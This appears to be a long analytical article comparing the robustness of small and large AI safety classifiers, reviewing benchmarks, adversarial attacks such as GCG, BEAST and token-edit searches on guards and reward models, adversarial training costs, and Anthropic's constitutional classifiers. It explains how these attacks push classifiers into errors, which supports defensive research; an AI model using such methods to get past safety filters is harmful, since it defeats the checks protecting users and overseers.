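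Llama Guard 3 8B loses 26 points of accuracy and the 1B loses 10, as the explanation predicts. ShieldGemma shows the opposite pattern, with the 2B losing 39 points and the 9B losing 28. The 9B also gets slightly more of the new prompts right than the 2B, 43 compared with 40.

These drops are misleading because the two groups contain different proportions of harmful prompts. About 62 percent of the public prompts are harmful, and 93 percent of the new ones are (135 of 145). A guard that lets most prompts through loses accuracy on the new ones even if it detects harm equally well in both groups. A guard that flagged everything would see its accuracy rise from 62 to 93 percent, while the best real guard in Young's test scores 51 percent on the new prompts.

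The share of harmful prompts flagged is a better measure. Young does not report it separately for public and new prompts, but the published figures allow a rough estimate if each guard passes the same share of harmless prompts in both groups.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful flagged, public (estimate) | Harmful flagged, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
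| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |

By this measure the larger guard loses less in both families, the opposite of what overfitting predicts. Nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's drop in accuracy comes from the change in proportions. The difference between the two Llama Guards is too small to mean much, given Young's 8.2-point margin of error for the new prompts. The difference between the ShieldGemmas is larger, with the 2B guard's recall falling by more than half and the 9B's by about a quarter. Any advantage the 2B has is limited to jailbreaks that were already public.

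Qwen3Guard 8B loses most of its recall on the new prompts, which fits Young's suspicion that some guards have learned the public benchmarks. Young tested only one size of Qwen3Guard, so the result cannot show whether a smaller version would have lost less recall. Young also acknowledges that the new prompts may differ in style or be harder, and that the study cannot prove that public test data leaked into training.

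Some of the new prompts are also doubtful tests of a guard. Young's examples include a customer's plea for a late refund and a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix. The study counts a miss when a guard passes prompts of these kinds, though many operators would want them to pass. Guards that flag readily score higher under such labels, and the two most accurate guards on the new prompts, Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, also made the most errors on harmless prompts.

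### What a decisive test would need

Young's data give one operating point per guard, and the bell-curve estimate compensates for this only if its assumption about the scores holds. A smaller guard can also catch more attacks than a larger one at a 5 percent false-positive rate but fewer at 1 percent.

For both families, a researcher could run a fuller test by recording the probability behind every verdict and comparing the two sizes at each false-positive rate. Running both sizes with several templates would show how much of the gap depends on the instructions. Testing at the low false-positive rates that operators want would also require many more harmless prompts than Young's 510.

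The benchmark by Artificial Analysis, made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, covers 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest (which checks whether guards block harmless prompts because of alarming words). It does not compare different sizes of guard within the same family and generation. It includes only one size each of ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, and its two Llama Guards, 3 8B and 4 12B, belong to different generations.

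Gpt-oss-safeguard is the only guard that the benchmark includes at two sizes, 20B and 120B, alongside the ordinary gpt-oss models at the same sizes. Artificial Analysis gave both sizes of each model identical instructions, which removes one of the problems in Young's comparison. But even the 20B version is larger than any guard Young tested, so this comparison provides little evidence about guards with 1 or 2 billion parameters. The benchmark also uses fixed public prompts, and it reports recall and the share of harmless prompts passed at a single operating point.

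### Rewording and consistency

A guard should give similar scores to two texts with the same meaning. If rewording a request changes its score, an attacker can keep rewording it until a version passes. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measures this sensitivity to paraphrase in several guards, including Llama Guard 3 1B, Granite Guardian 3.1 2B and ShieldGemma 2B. The small guards are inconsistent in much the same way as the larger ones.

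Further training to make scores agree across paraphrases helps guards of both sizes, and it brings the small guards' scores for different wordings of the same text much closer together. On this measure, small guards are neither especially weak nor better than large ones. Consistency is only part of robustness, because a guard that gave every text the same score would be perfectly consistent but unable to tell safe text from unsafe text.

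### Reward models under direct attack

Reward models, a related kind of classifier, provide better evidence on size. A reward model scores how good a chatbot's answer is, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Like a guard with a classification head, it produces a score instead of text. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three sizes of the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model. Its developers built the three versions from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and trained them on 26 million comparisons between answers.

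The test used 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones. In three of the four attacks, a program edited a bad answer until the model scored it above the good one. At each step it tried up to 256 edited versions, kept the 16 most promising and continued for up to 512 steps. The attacks differed in the edits they used:

- Simple edits change, delete or swap characters and words at random.
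- Gradient-guided edits use the model's own parameters to choose which tokens to replace.
- Natural-looking edits take replacements from another language model that predicts missing words.

The remaining attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score rose at all.

This design avoids the main problem in Young's comparison. An attack succeeds when it changes which of two answers a model scores higher, so a model's general tendency to give high or low scores doesn't affect the result. Tamber and colleagues also left out prompts on which any of the models already ranked a bad answer above a good one, so every attack started from a correct ranking.

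| Attack | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits: success rate (average steps) | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
| Gradient-guided edits: success rate (average steps) | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
| Natural-looking edits: success rate (average steps) | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |
| Inserted sentence: success rate | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The 3B model was the hardest to fool with all three kinds of edits, and the 1B and 8B models were about equally easy to fool. Inserted sentences rarely worked, but their success rate rose with model size and was more than four times as high on the 8B model as on the 1B. Tamber and colleagues conclude that robustness does not necessarily increase with size or with accuracy on ordinary tests.

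The comparison has only one model per size, so the 3B's lead could come from a lucky training run. The base models also differ, with the 8B built on Llama 3.1 and the smaller two on Llama 3.2. Size alone does not easily explain a dip at one size followed by a return to the old level.

The comparison changes if effort is measured in compute instead of steps. By the 2N rule, a step against the 8B model takes about eight times as much compute as a step against the 1B. Multiplying the average number of steps by model size gives a rough estimate of the compute an attack uses. By this estimate, the three kinds of edits used about six to nine times as much compute against the 8B model as against the 1B, and 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as against the 3B. The averages count a failed attack as 512 steps, which understates the compute for the 3B model in particular, because 43 percent of the simple-edit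 attacks on it failed. The 8B model would therefore be harder to break than the 1B for an attacker with limited computing power, but about equally hard for one whom the operator cuts off after a certain number of attempts.

In the same experiments, training mattered at least as much as size. Tamber and colleagues trained their own 3B reward model from the same Llama model as the Skywork 3B, but on much less data. Simple edits succeeded against it 93.3 percent of the time, versus 57.3 percent for the Skywork model. Strong adversarial training on simple edits then cut the rate to 29.7 percent without lowering the model's average accuracy on ordinary tests. This reduction was far larger than the one from increasing model size from 1B to 8B. The improvement did not carry over fully to other attacks, and natural-looking edits still succeeded 95 percent of the time.

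Attack success also depends heavily on the attacker's persistence. The team adversarially trained a search model (one that ranks passages by relevance) and attacked it at two levels of effort. The attack succeeded 9 percent of the time with 128 steps and a narrower search, and 78 percent of the time with 512 steps and the full search. A test with a fixed set of prompts, like Young's, involves no further attempts, so a guard's score on it is weak evidence of how long the guard would withstand a determined attacker.

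These attacks targeted reward models rather than guards, and their edits often turn the text into nonsense. An attacker who wants useful help from a chatbot has to keep the request intelligible, and so could not use many of the edits that worked here.

### GuardNet and other very small classifiers

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that varied training examples and a well-chosen threshold matter more for robustness than scale. Their detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections has about 47 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest Qwen3Guard. It averages the scores of three small BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads text both forward and backward. One rarely raises false alarms, another flags aggressively, and the third tries to identify the type of attack.

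GuardNet's best result, an F1 of 0.92, comes from only 50 prompts. A language model wrote the prompts, and the team acknowledges that the prompts may repeat publicly known attacks that also appear in the training data. The score also depends on picking the best threshold, 0.65. At the usual 0.5, F1 is 0.77.

The team then compared GuardNet with other models on 200 JailbreakBench prompts that it had kept out of training, half of them harmful. The figures below use the threshold that gives each model its highest F1.

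| Model | Parameters | F1 | AUC | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.2B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 87% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 91% | 8% |
| GuardNet | 47M | 0.71 | 0.75 | 85% | 53% |
| Deepset's injection detector | 184M | 0.70 | 0.65 | 81% | 50% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8B | 0.69 | 0.74 | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6B | 0.43 | 0.80 | 28% | 3% |
| Flagging everything | – | 0.67 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |

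GuardNet beats a detector four times its size, but two of the larger language models score clearly higher. GuardNet flags more than half of the harmless prompts, and its F1 is only slightly higher than flagging every prompt would give. Llama 3.1 8B catches more of the harmful prompts and flags less than a sixth as many harmless ones. Its lead may be greater than its reported F1 suggests, because the rates at which it flags harmful and harmless prompts imply an F1 of 0.91.

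F1 alone is a poor guide here, as Qwen2.5 7B's results show. The model has the third-highest AUC in the table, but it flags so little that its F1 is lower than flagging everything would give. The language models' AUC values are only rough, however, because Neves and colleagues had a single operating point for each model. These values are therefore not strictly comparable with those of the dedicated detectors.

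These results do not isolate the effect of size, because the four language models are general-purpose chatbots prompted to act as classifiers, while GuardNet had special training. Three of the chatbots have between 7 and 8 billion parameters, yet their F1 scores range from 0.43 to 0.83. The team also did not train a larger GuardNet on the same data, which would have tested its hypothesis directly.

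GuardNet's development does support the part of the hypothesis about data. When the team removed sources with overly restrictive licenses, F1 fell by about 0.16, and training longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.02.

It is also unclear how well the 200 prompts measure robustness. JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly plain, undisguised requests, so a detector that checks for signs of a jailbreak has little to find in them. This may explain why another detector, from Protect AI, had a perfect score on the 50 written prompts but an F1 of zero on JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues see the drop as evidence of memorization, but a detector that does not flag plain harmful requests may be working as its developers intended.

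The paper cites other cases in which very simple classifiers beat larger guards. Corll's linear classifier, which uses short character sequences, had an F1 of 0.92 on a test where Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59. Galinkin and Sablotny, at NVIDIA, combined a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with a ready-made text-embedding model and reached 0.96 on a jailbreak collection where the first Prompt Guard reached 0.30. Results like these may depend heavily on training data that resemble the test data. Fomin, whom Neves and colleagues also cite, found that the usual way of splitting data can raise a detector's AUC by up to 8.4 points compared with testing on a dataset excluded from training.

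GuardNet does have advantages that accuracy scores don't measure. It takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than the language models on the same hardware. It also cannot write text, so it avoids a failure that Young found in two guards built on language models. Nemotron Safety Guard 8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6 and 11.1 percent of their replies, respectively, and sometimes produced the harmful material they should have blocked. A guard of any size can avoid this failure by using a classification head.

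## Classifiers from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters under optimized attack

Released guards rarely differ only in size, and most tests of them use prompts written in advance. Howe and colleagues avoided both problems in a 2025 study at ICML, a machine learning conference. They trained classifiers of many sizes in the same way, then attacked each one with a search aimed at that classifier, one text at a time. However, these classifiers are not guards, and most of them sort emails, film reviews or pairs of words.

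### The models and the tasks

Most of the results come from Pythia, a set of ten language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models have similar architectures and were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens of public data, so size is nearly the only systematic difference between them. The team replaced each model's output matrix with a classification head, which reduced the smallest to 7.6 million parameters and the largest to 11.6 billion. In the smallest classifier, the input embeddings account for about 6.4 million parameters, as many as the discarded matrix held, which leaves only about 1.2 million to process the text.

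The team also used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These are much closer to the models behind current guards but less suited to a controlled comparison. They span a narrower range of sizes, Alibaba has not released their training data, and the amount of data probably differed between models. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the others on 10.5 trillion.

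Each model was trained on 20,000 labeled examples of a task, with three passes over the data. The accuracies below are for the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers before any attack, using each one's worst training run.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
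| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations an assistant is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations an assistant is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |

The Harmless task comes closest to moderation. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, study co-author Gleave (2024) suggested that a classifier of this kind could filter a model's outputs. The resemblance is loose, because this classifier ranks two conversations, whereas a guard judges one conversation against a policy. The classifier is also not very accurate. Even the largest Qwen2.5 version reached only 71 percent in its worst run, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

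### Three attacks

Every attack appends a short string of tokens to the text and leaves the rest alone:

- RandomToken adds ten random tokens and keeps drawing new sets of ten until the classifier errs or the budget runs out.
- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) improves ten arbitrary tokens through gradient-guided swaps, trying 128 in each iteration and keeping the best.
- BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step, and needs the classifier's scores but not its parameters.

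An attack succeeds if the classifier labels the text correctly without the string but incorrectly with it. This counts both spam that gets through and ordinary email flagged as spam, though only the first would correspond to a jailbreak. A classifier that leans toward one label is harder to push away from that label and easier to push toward it, so counting both kinds of mistake should make readiness to flag distort these comparisons less than it distorted Young's.

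The team set the strength of GCG so that success rates would not all be near 0 or 100 percent, using ten iterations on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch and two on the other tasks. Success rates can therefore be compared between model sizes on the same task, but not between tasks.

### Size without adversarial training

On film reviews, larger classifiers were much harder to fool. GCG succeeded almost 100 percent of the time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, the trend reversed for much of the size range, and the classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than the one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference.

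Larger Pythia classifiers were more robust on average across the tasks, but the gain per parameter was small. Gleave estimated that the attack success rate on spam fell from roughly 90 to 10 percent over the whole size range, about a thousandfold increase in parameters, and called this "really quite inefficient".

Qwen2.5 gave a different mix, with some benefit from size on Harmless and none on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training data are partly responsible. Larger models wrote much of the text that Qwen2.5 learned from, which may have passed their robustness on simple tasks down to the small models. If so, the same could apply to the smallest Qwen3Guard. (When the team tested Qwen2.5's chat versions on refusing harmful requests, robustness did rise steadily with size, probably because those models had already had safety training.)

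Chance also has a large effect on robustness. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early account of the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers from copies of the same Pythia model saved during the last 3 percent of its pretraining. The copies were nearly identical, yet the classifiers differed widely in robustness. Changing the random seed had a similar effect. These differences could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. The team's explanation is that training can produce many different solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, but only some of them resist attack.

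This complicates comparisons between released guards, because an 8B guard is less than ten times the size of a 1B guard and most families have only one training run per size.

### What more attack compute achieves

The results are much tidier from the attacker's side. Against every model, success rose smoothly as the attacker spent more compute. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute spent, the relationship is roughly

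log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log κ + b.

The quantity ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success, and under the formula these odds grow as a power of compute. In an invented example, the slope a is 0.5 and an attack works 10 percent of the time, so its odds are 1 to 9. Four times the compute doubles the odds, which raises the success rate to 18 percent. A hundred times the compute multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the success rate to 53 percent. When a is smaller, the attacker gains less from extra compute.

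To compare sizes, the team divided attack compute by the model's pretraining compute. For Pythia, this amounts to counting attack iterations, because compute per iteration and pretraining compute both grow in proportion to parameter count. Larger Pythia classifiers took more iterations to fool, but Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took about the same number, so attacking the larger Qwen2.5 models required more compute only because each iteration did.

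Larger Pythia classifiers also tended to have a smaller *a* under GCG on four of the six tasks, meaning that extra compute helped the attacker less. Size hardly affected *a* on PasswordMatch and WordLength. Under BEAST, extra compute helped the attacker more against larger models on the spam task. The benefit of size therefore depends on the attack as well as the task. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence in chat models. From 0.5B to 7B parameters, the compute needed to succeed half the time grew about 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for low-compute attacks with ready-made templates.

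### The adversarial training loop

All the classifiers so far had seen only ordinary text. Howe and colleagues then trained the Pythia classifiers and the Qwen2.5 classifiers up to 7B to withstand attacks, in repeated rounds:

1. Draw 200 examples at random from the original training set and attack each one.
2. Add the attacked texts, with their correct labels, to a pool that carries over from round to round.
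3. Assemble 1,000 training examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest from the 20,000 clean ones.
4. Train the classifier on these examples, save a copy for testing and start the next round.

The first round therefore trains on 200 attacked texts and 800 clean ones. From the fourth round on, each round trains on 800 attacked texts and 200 clean ones. Once the pool holds more than 800 texts, the selection favors recent ones and those that the classifier still gets wrong. The clean texts are meant to keep the classifier from forgetting its original task, and this worked, since accuracy on clean text usually stayed level or improved.

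The attack in step 1 grows stronger during training, from 8 iterations of GCG at the start to 64 at the end. If its strength stayed constant, it would soon stop finding texts that fool the classifier, leaving little to train on.

Most of the compute goes into that search. In the final round, 64 iterations with 128 candidate swaps each on 200 texts make about 1.6 million trials, whereas the training step covers only 1,000 texts. Reusing calculations for the unchanged part of the text saves work, but the search still takes far more compute than the training. Howe and colleagues point out that there are less compute-intensive ways to find attacks, such as altering a model's internal representations directly instead of searching for tokens. Using one of these might considerably reduce the compute a defender needs.

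Smaller classifiers had more rounds than larger ones so that all would use similar amounts of compute. A classifier with 1 billion parameters had 8 rounds. But the team set a minimum of 5 rounds and a maximum of 60, which left the largest classifier with 5 and the smallest with 60. Each round for the largest used about 1,500 times as much compute, so it still used over a hundred times as much in total.

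### Fewer rounds but more compute for larger classifiers

Adversarial training reduced attack success far more than increasing model size did. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent in five rounds of training, in which the classifier saw at most 1,000 attacked texts. The test attack, with 128 iterations, was stronger than any used in training. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001 percent of a Pythia model's pretraining compute worked half the time before adversarial training, and less than 10 percent of the time after the defender had used 0.001 percent of pretraining compute on adversarial training.

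Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute, because each round used more. Howe and colleagues describe them as more sample-efficient and less compute-efficient. Larger classifiers that started out more robust kept their lead, but adversarial training did not widen it.

The paper shows these trends in graphs, without fitted numbers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) fits power laws to the released data for Pythia classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters. It estimates how much adversarial training compute is needed to reduce the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack to 10 percent. On spam, the compute needed grows with the parameter count N as N^0.60, while the number of training examples needed falls as N^−0.42. The table gives the compute exponent for each of the four tasks and what it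 implies for a classifier ten times larger.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Compute for a classifier 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times as much |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times as much |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times as much |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times as much |

All the exponents are below 1, so the compute needed for the defense grows more slowly than the model. On spam, it falls from about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute for the smallest classifier to 0.03 percent for the one with 2.6 billion parameters. Canale concludes that scaling helps, while Howe and colleagues call the same larger models less compute-efficient. Both are right, because the first description is relative to pretraining compute and the second is absolute. The 2.6-billion-parameter classifier needs over 30 times as much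 compute as the smallest one to reach the same 10 percent.

For most guard developers, the absolute cost matters more than its share of the pretraining cost, because they build on a downloaded base model and did not pay to pretrain it.

The exponents may also be too low, because small classifiers trained for more rounds against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which could have made them harder to attack. The four smallest classifiers all followed the same schedule, but on their own they give an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the difference in training lowered the exponents.

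All 16 spam runs in the reanalysis reached the 10 percent target, including those of the smallest classifier. In the 2024 account, small models seemed to level off at a worse success rate than large ones after 30 rounds, though they might have needed many more rounds for a fair comparison. On spam, at least, more rounds were enough to bring the smallest model to the target.

The source of the attacked examples determines whether a developer should care more about sample efficiency or compute efficiency. If a program generates them by the thousand, compute is the constraint. Examples from paid testers who spend hours looking for a single jailbreak are scarce and expensive, so a larger classifier that learns more from each one could be worth the extra training compute. The 2024 account makes this argument and calls the advantage of bigger models in such cases "profound". But a larger guard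 would also use more compute on every request it screens, which neither measure of efficiency includes.

### Transfer to attacks not seen in training

Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on one attack and tested them on others, because an operator cannot train on attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Classifier size made little difference when only the attack's strength or search method changed. Classifiers of every size that had trained against GCG with up to 64 iterations also resisted GCG with 128 iterations. They resisted BEAST too, roughly in proportion to how well they resisted GCG. BEAST is the weaker attack, so this transfer was easier than the reverse.

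Defending against a strong attack after training on a weak one is harder, and the evidence on how size affects this has changed. In the 2024 account, classifiers trained on RandomToken became more resistant to GCG only if they were large enough. The later study used a stronger version of GCG and found that small classifiers gained more. The attack's success rate against them fell from above 95 percent to below 75 percent, while the larger ones, which had started out more robust, improved less. The team suspects that random strings teach small models a simple rule, such as treating odd endings as suspicious, that large models have already learned. According to Canale, however, no classifier of any size trained on random strings got GCG's success rate down to 10 percent. The lowest success rates on the four tasks ranged from 15 to 35 percent.

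Larger models had the clearest advantage when the string appeared in a different position than in training, where all the attacks had put it at the end. When GCG inserted it 90 percent of the way through the text, the larger Pythia classifiers kept most of their robustness. The smaller ones improved more slowly with further training, and some stopped improving. No size reliably resisted a string at the beginning, though the team ran that test with only one random seed because attacking the start of the text takes much more computing.

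The size needed for transfer seems to depend on task difficulty. The smallest Qwen2.5 classifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, resisted the moved string on Spam but not on Harmless. Judging harm is harder than detecting spam, so small guards might be at a greater disadvantage here than small spam filters.

The attack still used ten-token gibberish strings produced by the same algorithm, but placed them at the beginning of an email instead of the end. A jailbreaker who switches from a role-play to a cipher changes the attack far more. If moving the string defeats an 11.6-billion-parameter classifier, adding parameters is unlikely to prepare a guard for attacks unlike any it has trained on.

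Varying the attacks used in training may improve robustness more than increasing model size. Tamber and colleagues tested this on a reranker, a model that scores how relevant a passage is to a search, keeping its size fixed at 0.6 billion parameters. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score 21.1 percent of the time. After adversarial training against gradient-guided token swaps, which are close relatives of GCG, insertions still worked 21.8 percent of the time. Training against inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.2 percent but left the model slightly easier to fool with token swaps. Combining several methods gave most of the protection against both attacks. Insertions then worked 0.32 percent of the time, and a successful token-swap attack took more than twice as many steps as against the original model.

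### Attack compute against defense compute

Attackers and defenders can both buy more computing power, so Howe and colleagues asked who gains more from it. They plotted the attack compute A needed for a 2 percent success rate against the compute D that the defender had spent on adversarial training. With both axes on logarithmic scales, the points for each model lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

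A = c · D^s.

The constant c sets the height of the line, and s is its slope. If s were 1, doubling the defender's compute would double the compute the attacker needs, but s was below 1 for every model size in the study.

The paper does not report the slopes, so s = 0.6 is used here only as an illustration. It is unrelated to Canale's 0.60, which describes how defense costs grow with model size. With s = 0.6, doubling D multiplies A by 2^0.6, so the attacker needs about 1.5 times as much compute. Doubling the attacker's compute takes 3.2 times as much from the defender, and increasing it tenfold takes 46 times as much. The actual slopes were lower still for attacks the classifier had not trained on. Gleave had been more hopeful in a 2024 talk, saying that twice the adversarial training would force an attacker to use twice the compute.

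Gleave said that defense took orders of magnitude more compute than attack and described the balance as "very offense dominated". But the defender trains once, whereas A is the compute needed to attack a single text. At a 2 percent success rate, an attacker who needs a new string for each text has to attack about 50 texts for every one that gets through. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak avoids this repeated work. The compute balance therefore doesn't directly show who would win in practice.

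#### Why larger models might favor the defender

Dividing both sides of the formula by D gives the attacker's cost relative to the defender's:

A / D = c · D^(s − 1).

Because s is below 1, the exponent is negative and the ratio falls as D grows. With s = 0.6, each doubling of D cuts the ratio by about a quarter. More adversarial training always increases the compute needed to attack a given model, but the defender's compute grows faster than the attacker's.

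A higher c would reduce the attacker's advantage. In the team's spam results, the lines for larger models are higher, so the attacker needs more compute to overcome the same amount of defense compute. Suppose a defender uses 100 units of compute on a small model and an attacker needs 1 unit to break it. With the same defense compute, the attacker would need 10 units to break a larger model with ten times the c, and 100 units, as much as the defender used, to break one with a hundred times the c. Howe and colleagues argue that if the lines keep rising with model size, attack will eventually take more compute than defense.

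That conclusion is an extrapolation, because the measurements stop at 11.6 billion parameters and the attacker had the advantage at every size tested. It depends on c continuing to grow at larger sizes and on nobody finding an attack that needs much less compute. Part of the growth in c comes from each attack step taking more compute against a larger classifier. That extra compute gives no protection when attackers probe a guard inside a company's chatbot, because the company pays to run the guard.

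Gleave also cautioned that although bigger models are harder to exploit, they are more valuable to exploit, so the balance stays the same. This applies more to chatbots than to guards, because an attacker who fools a guard gains access to the model behind it, and enlarging the guard does not make that model more useful to the attacker.

Gleave has since become more optimistic about defense. In the introduction to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host attributes the change to models that reason in writing, monitoring of that reasoning and of models' internal states, and the strong safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic now have against biological and similar weapons. The host does not list larger classifiers among the reasons.

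### Spam and review classifiers as stand-ins for guards

These classifiers are built much like streaming guards, which also use classification heads. Using emails and film reviews makes it easy to tell whether an attack has worked, since a spam email with ten stray tokens at the end is still spam. The general patterns, such as the large effect of adversarial training and the role of luck, probably carry over to guards, but the specific numbers probably do not.

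One reason is the kind of attack. GCG needs the classifier's parameters, and BEAST needs its scores. An outsider who attacks a commercial guard usually has neither and sees only whether a request went through. People who jailbreak chatbots also tend to rewrite the request itself. According to The Cognitive Revolution's introduction, the most effective jailbreaks in recent tests by FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, were mostly social engineering and pressure, with scrambled characters and other obfuscation adding a little. None of the three attacks in the study resembles this, and a classifier could learn to ignore strange strings without getting better at detecting a harmful request hidden behind a cover story.

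In another respect, the attacker's task in the study is too easy. A string that gets a prompt past a guard may also confuse the guarded model, or fail to stop it from refusing.

A simpler filter for gibberish, which measures how improbable a text is, worked poorly when Howe and colleagues tried it on 21 texts attacked with BEAST. The attack made the text less probable on average in only 9 of them, and ordinary texts varied so much that any cutoff would have blocked many harmless ones or missed many attacks.

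The classifiers' low accuracy on Harmless weakens what should be the best guide to moderation. Attacking only texts that the classifier got right works for spam, where nearly all correct answers reflect a real ability to tell spam from other messages. Suppose that on Harmless a classifier labels some texts reliably and the rest at random. To score 59.4 percent, the smallest Pythia classifier would have to label about 19 percent of the texts reliably and get half of the rest right by chance. Two thirds of its correct answers would then be due to chance, and an attack could presumably overturn those with very little effort. For the largest, which scored 68.8 percent, the share would be 45 percent. A larger classifier could therefore look more robust on Harmless merely because a smaller share of its correct answers is due to chance.

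## Anthropic's classifiers trained at five sizes

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to guard against chemical-weapons requests, using five sizes of the same Claude model and the same training data for each. At the same false-positive limits, the larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks. This is the clearest evidence from any developer that size helps, although it comes from a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic does not disclose how large the models are.

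### How the guards are trained

Training starts from a constitution, a list of rules in plain language that sorts topics into harmful and harmless. In the chemical-weapons version, the harmful topics include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The harmless topics include school chemistry, household products, and crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making counterfeit money, because this guard should screen only for chemical weapons and leave other crimes to other safeguards.

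The team turns the rules into training data in several steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse, writes prompts on every topic in the constitution and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
2. The team transforms these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them or putting them into known jailbreak styles, sometimes several at once.
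3. For some versions, a model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new attacks. Together with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous topics, these make up less than 2 percent of the training examples.
4. The team adds harmless prompts and answers from contractors, to keep false alarms down.

The automated attacks in step 3 need careful selection because many of them did not really answer the harmful question, and training on those made the classifiers worse. The team left step 3 out of the chemical-weapons guards because the harmless examples it produced were too close to the forbidden topics.

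The input classifier receives the prompt in a template with a question about whether the prompt is harmful, and it outputs the answer as the next token. It also learns to flag any attempt to teach the guarded model a cipher, regardless of the message's content, because the output classifier could not read an encoded answer.

The output classifier has a classification head that produces a score s_k after each token k. Its training minimizes

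L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T.

Here T is the length of the answer, y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, and p_k is the predicted probability of harm after k tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as p_k moves away from y. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, weighted by λ and included to limit overfitting.

The prediction p_k changes during training:

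p_k = (1 − ω) · s_k + ω · max(s_1, …, s_k).

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, which shifts the prediction from each token's own score to the highest score so far. Under the maximum, scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 give predictions of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the guard works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token provides a training signal.

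Scoring every token helps only if the guard stops the answer before it reveals harmful information. The team cut off each blocked answer at the token where its score crossed the threshold and checked whether a user would already have seen harmful information. This happened in 117 of 10,000 attacks.

In a side experiment, both kinds of classifier were more accurate when they gave their verdict as a next token than when they used a head. The team still used a head for the output classifier, where the difference was smaller, because it makes streaming simpler. In another experiment, classifiers did better when they started from a model with no chatbot training, perhaps because such training teaches a broader idea of harm than the constitution's.

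### The five models and the test

The five models come from the Claude 3 Sonnet series, and the paper labels them only XS, S, M, L and XL. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a later Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used the same models and reports that L takes about 25 percent as much compute to run as XL, M 9 percent, S 2 percent and XS 0.6 percent. By the 2N rule, XL would have roughly 170 times as many parameters as XS. That is a much wider range than any released guard family covers, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether XS is closer to 100 million parameters or to a billion.

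Sharma and colleagues gave all five models the same amount of training data and the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They left out examples longer than 100,000 tokens.

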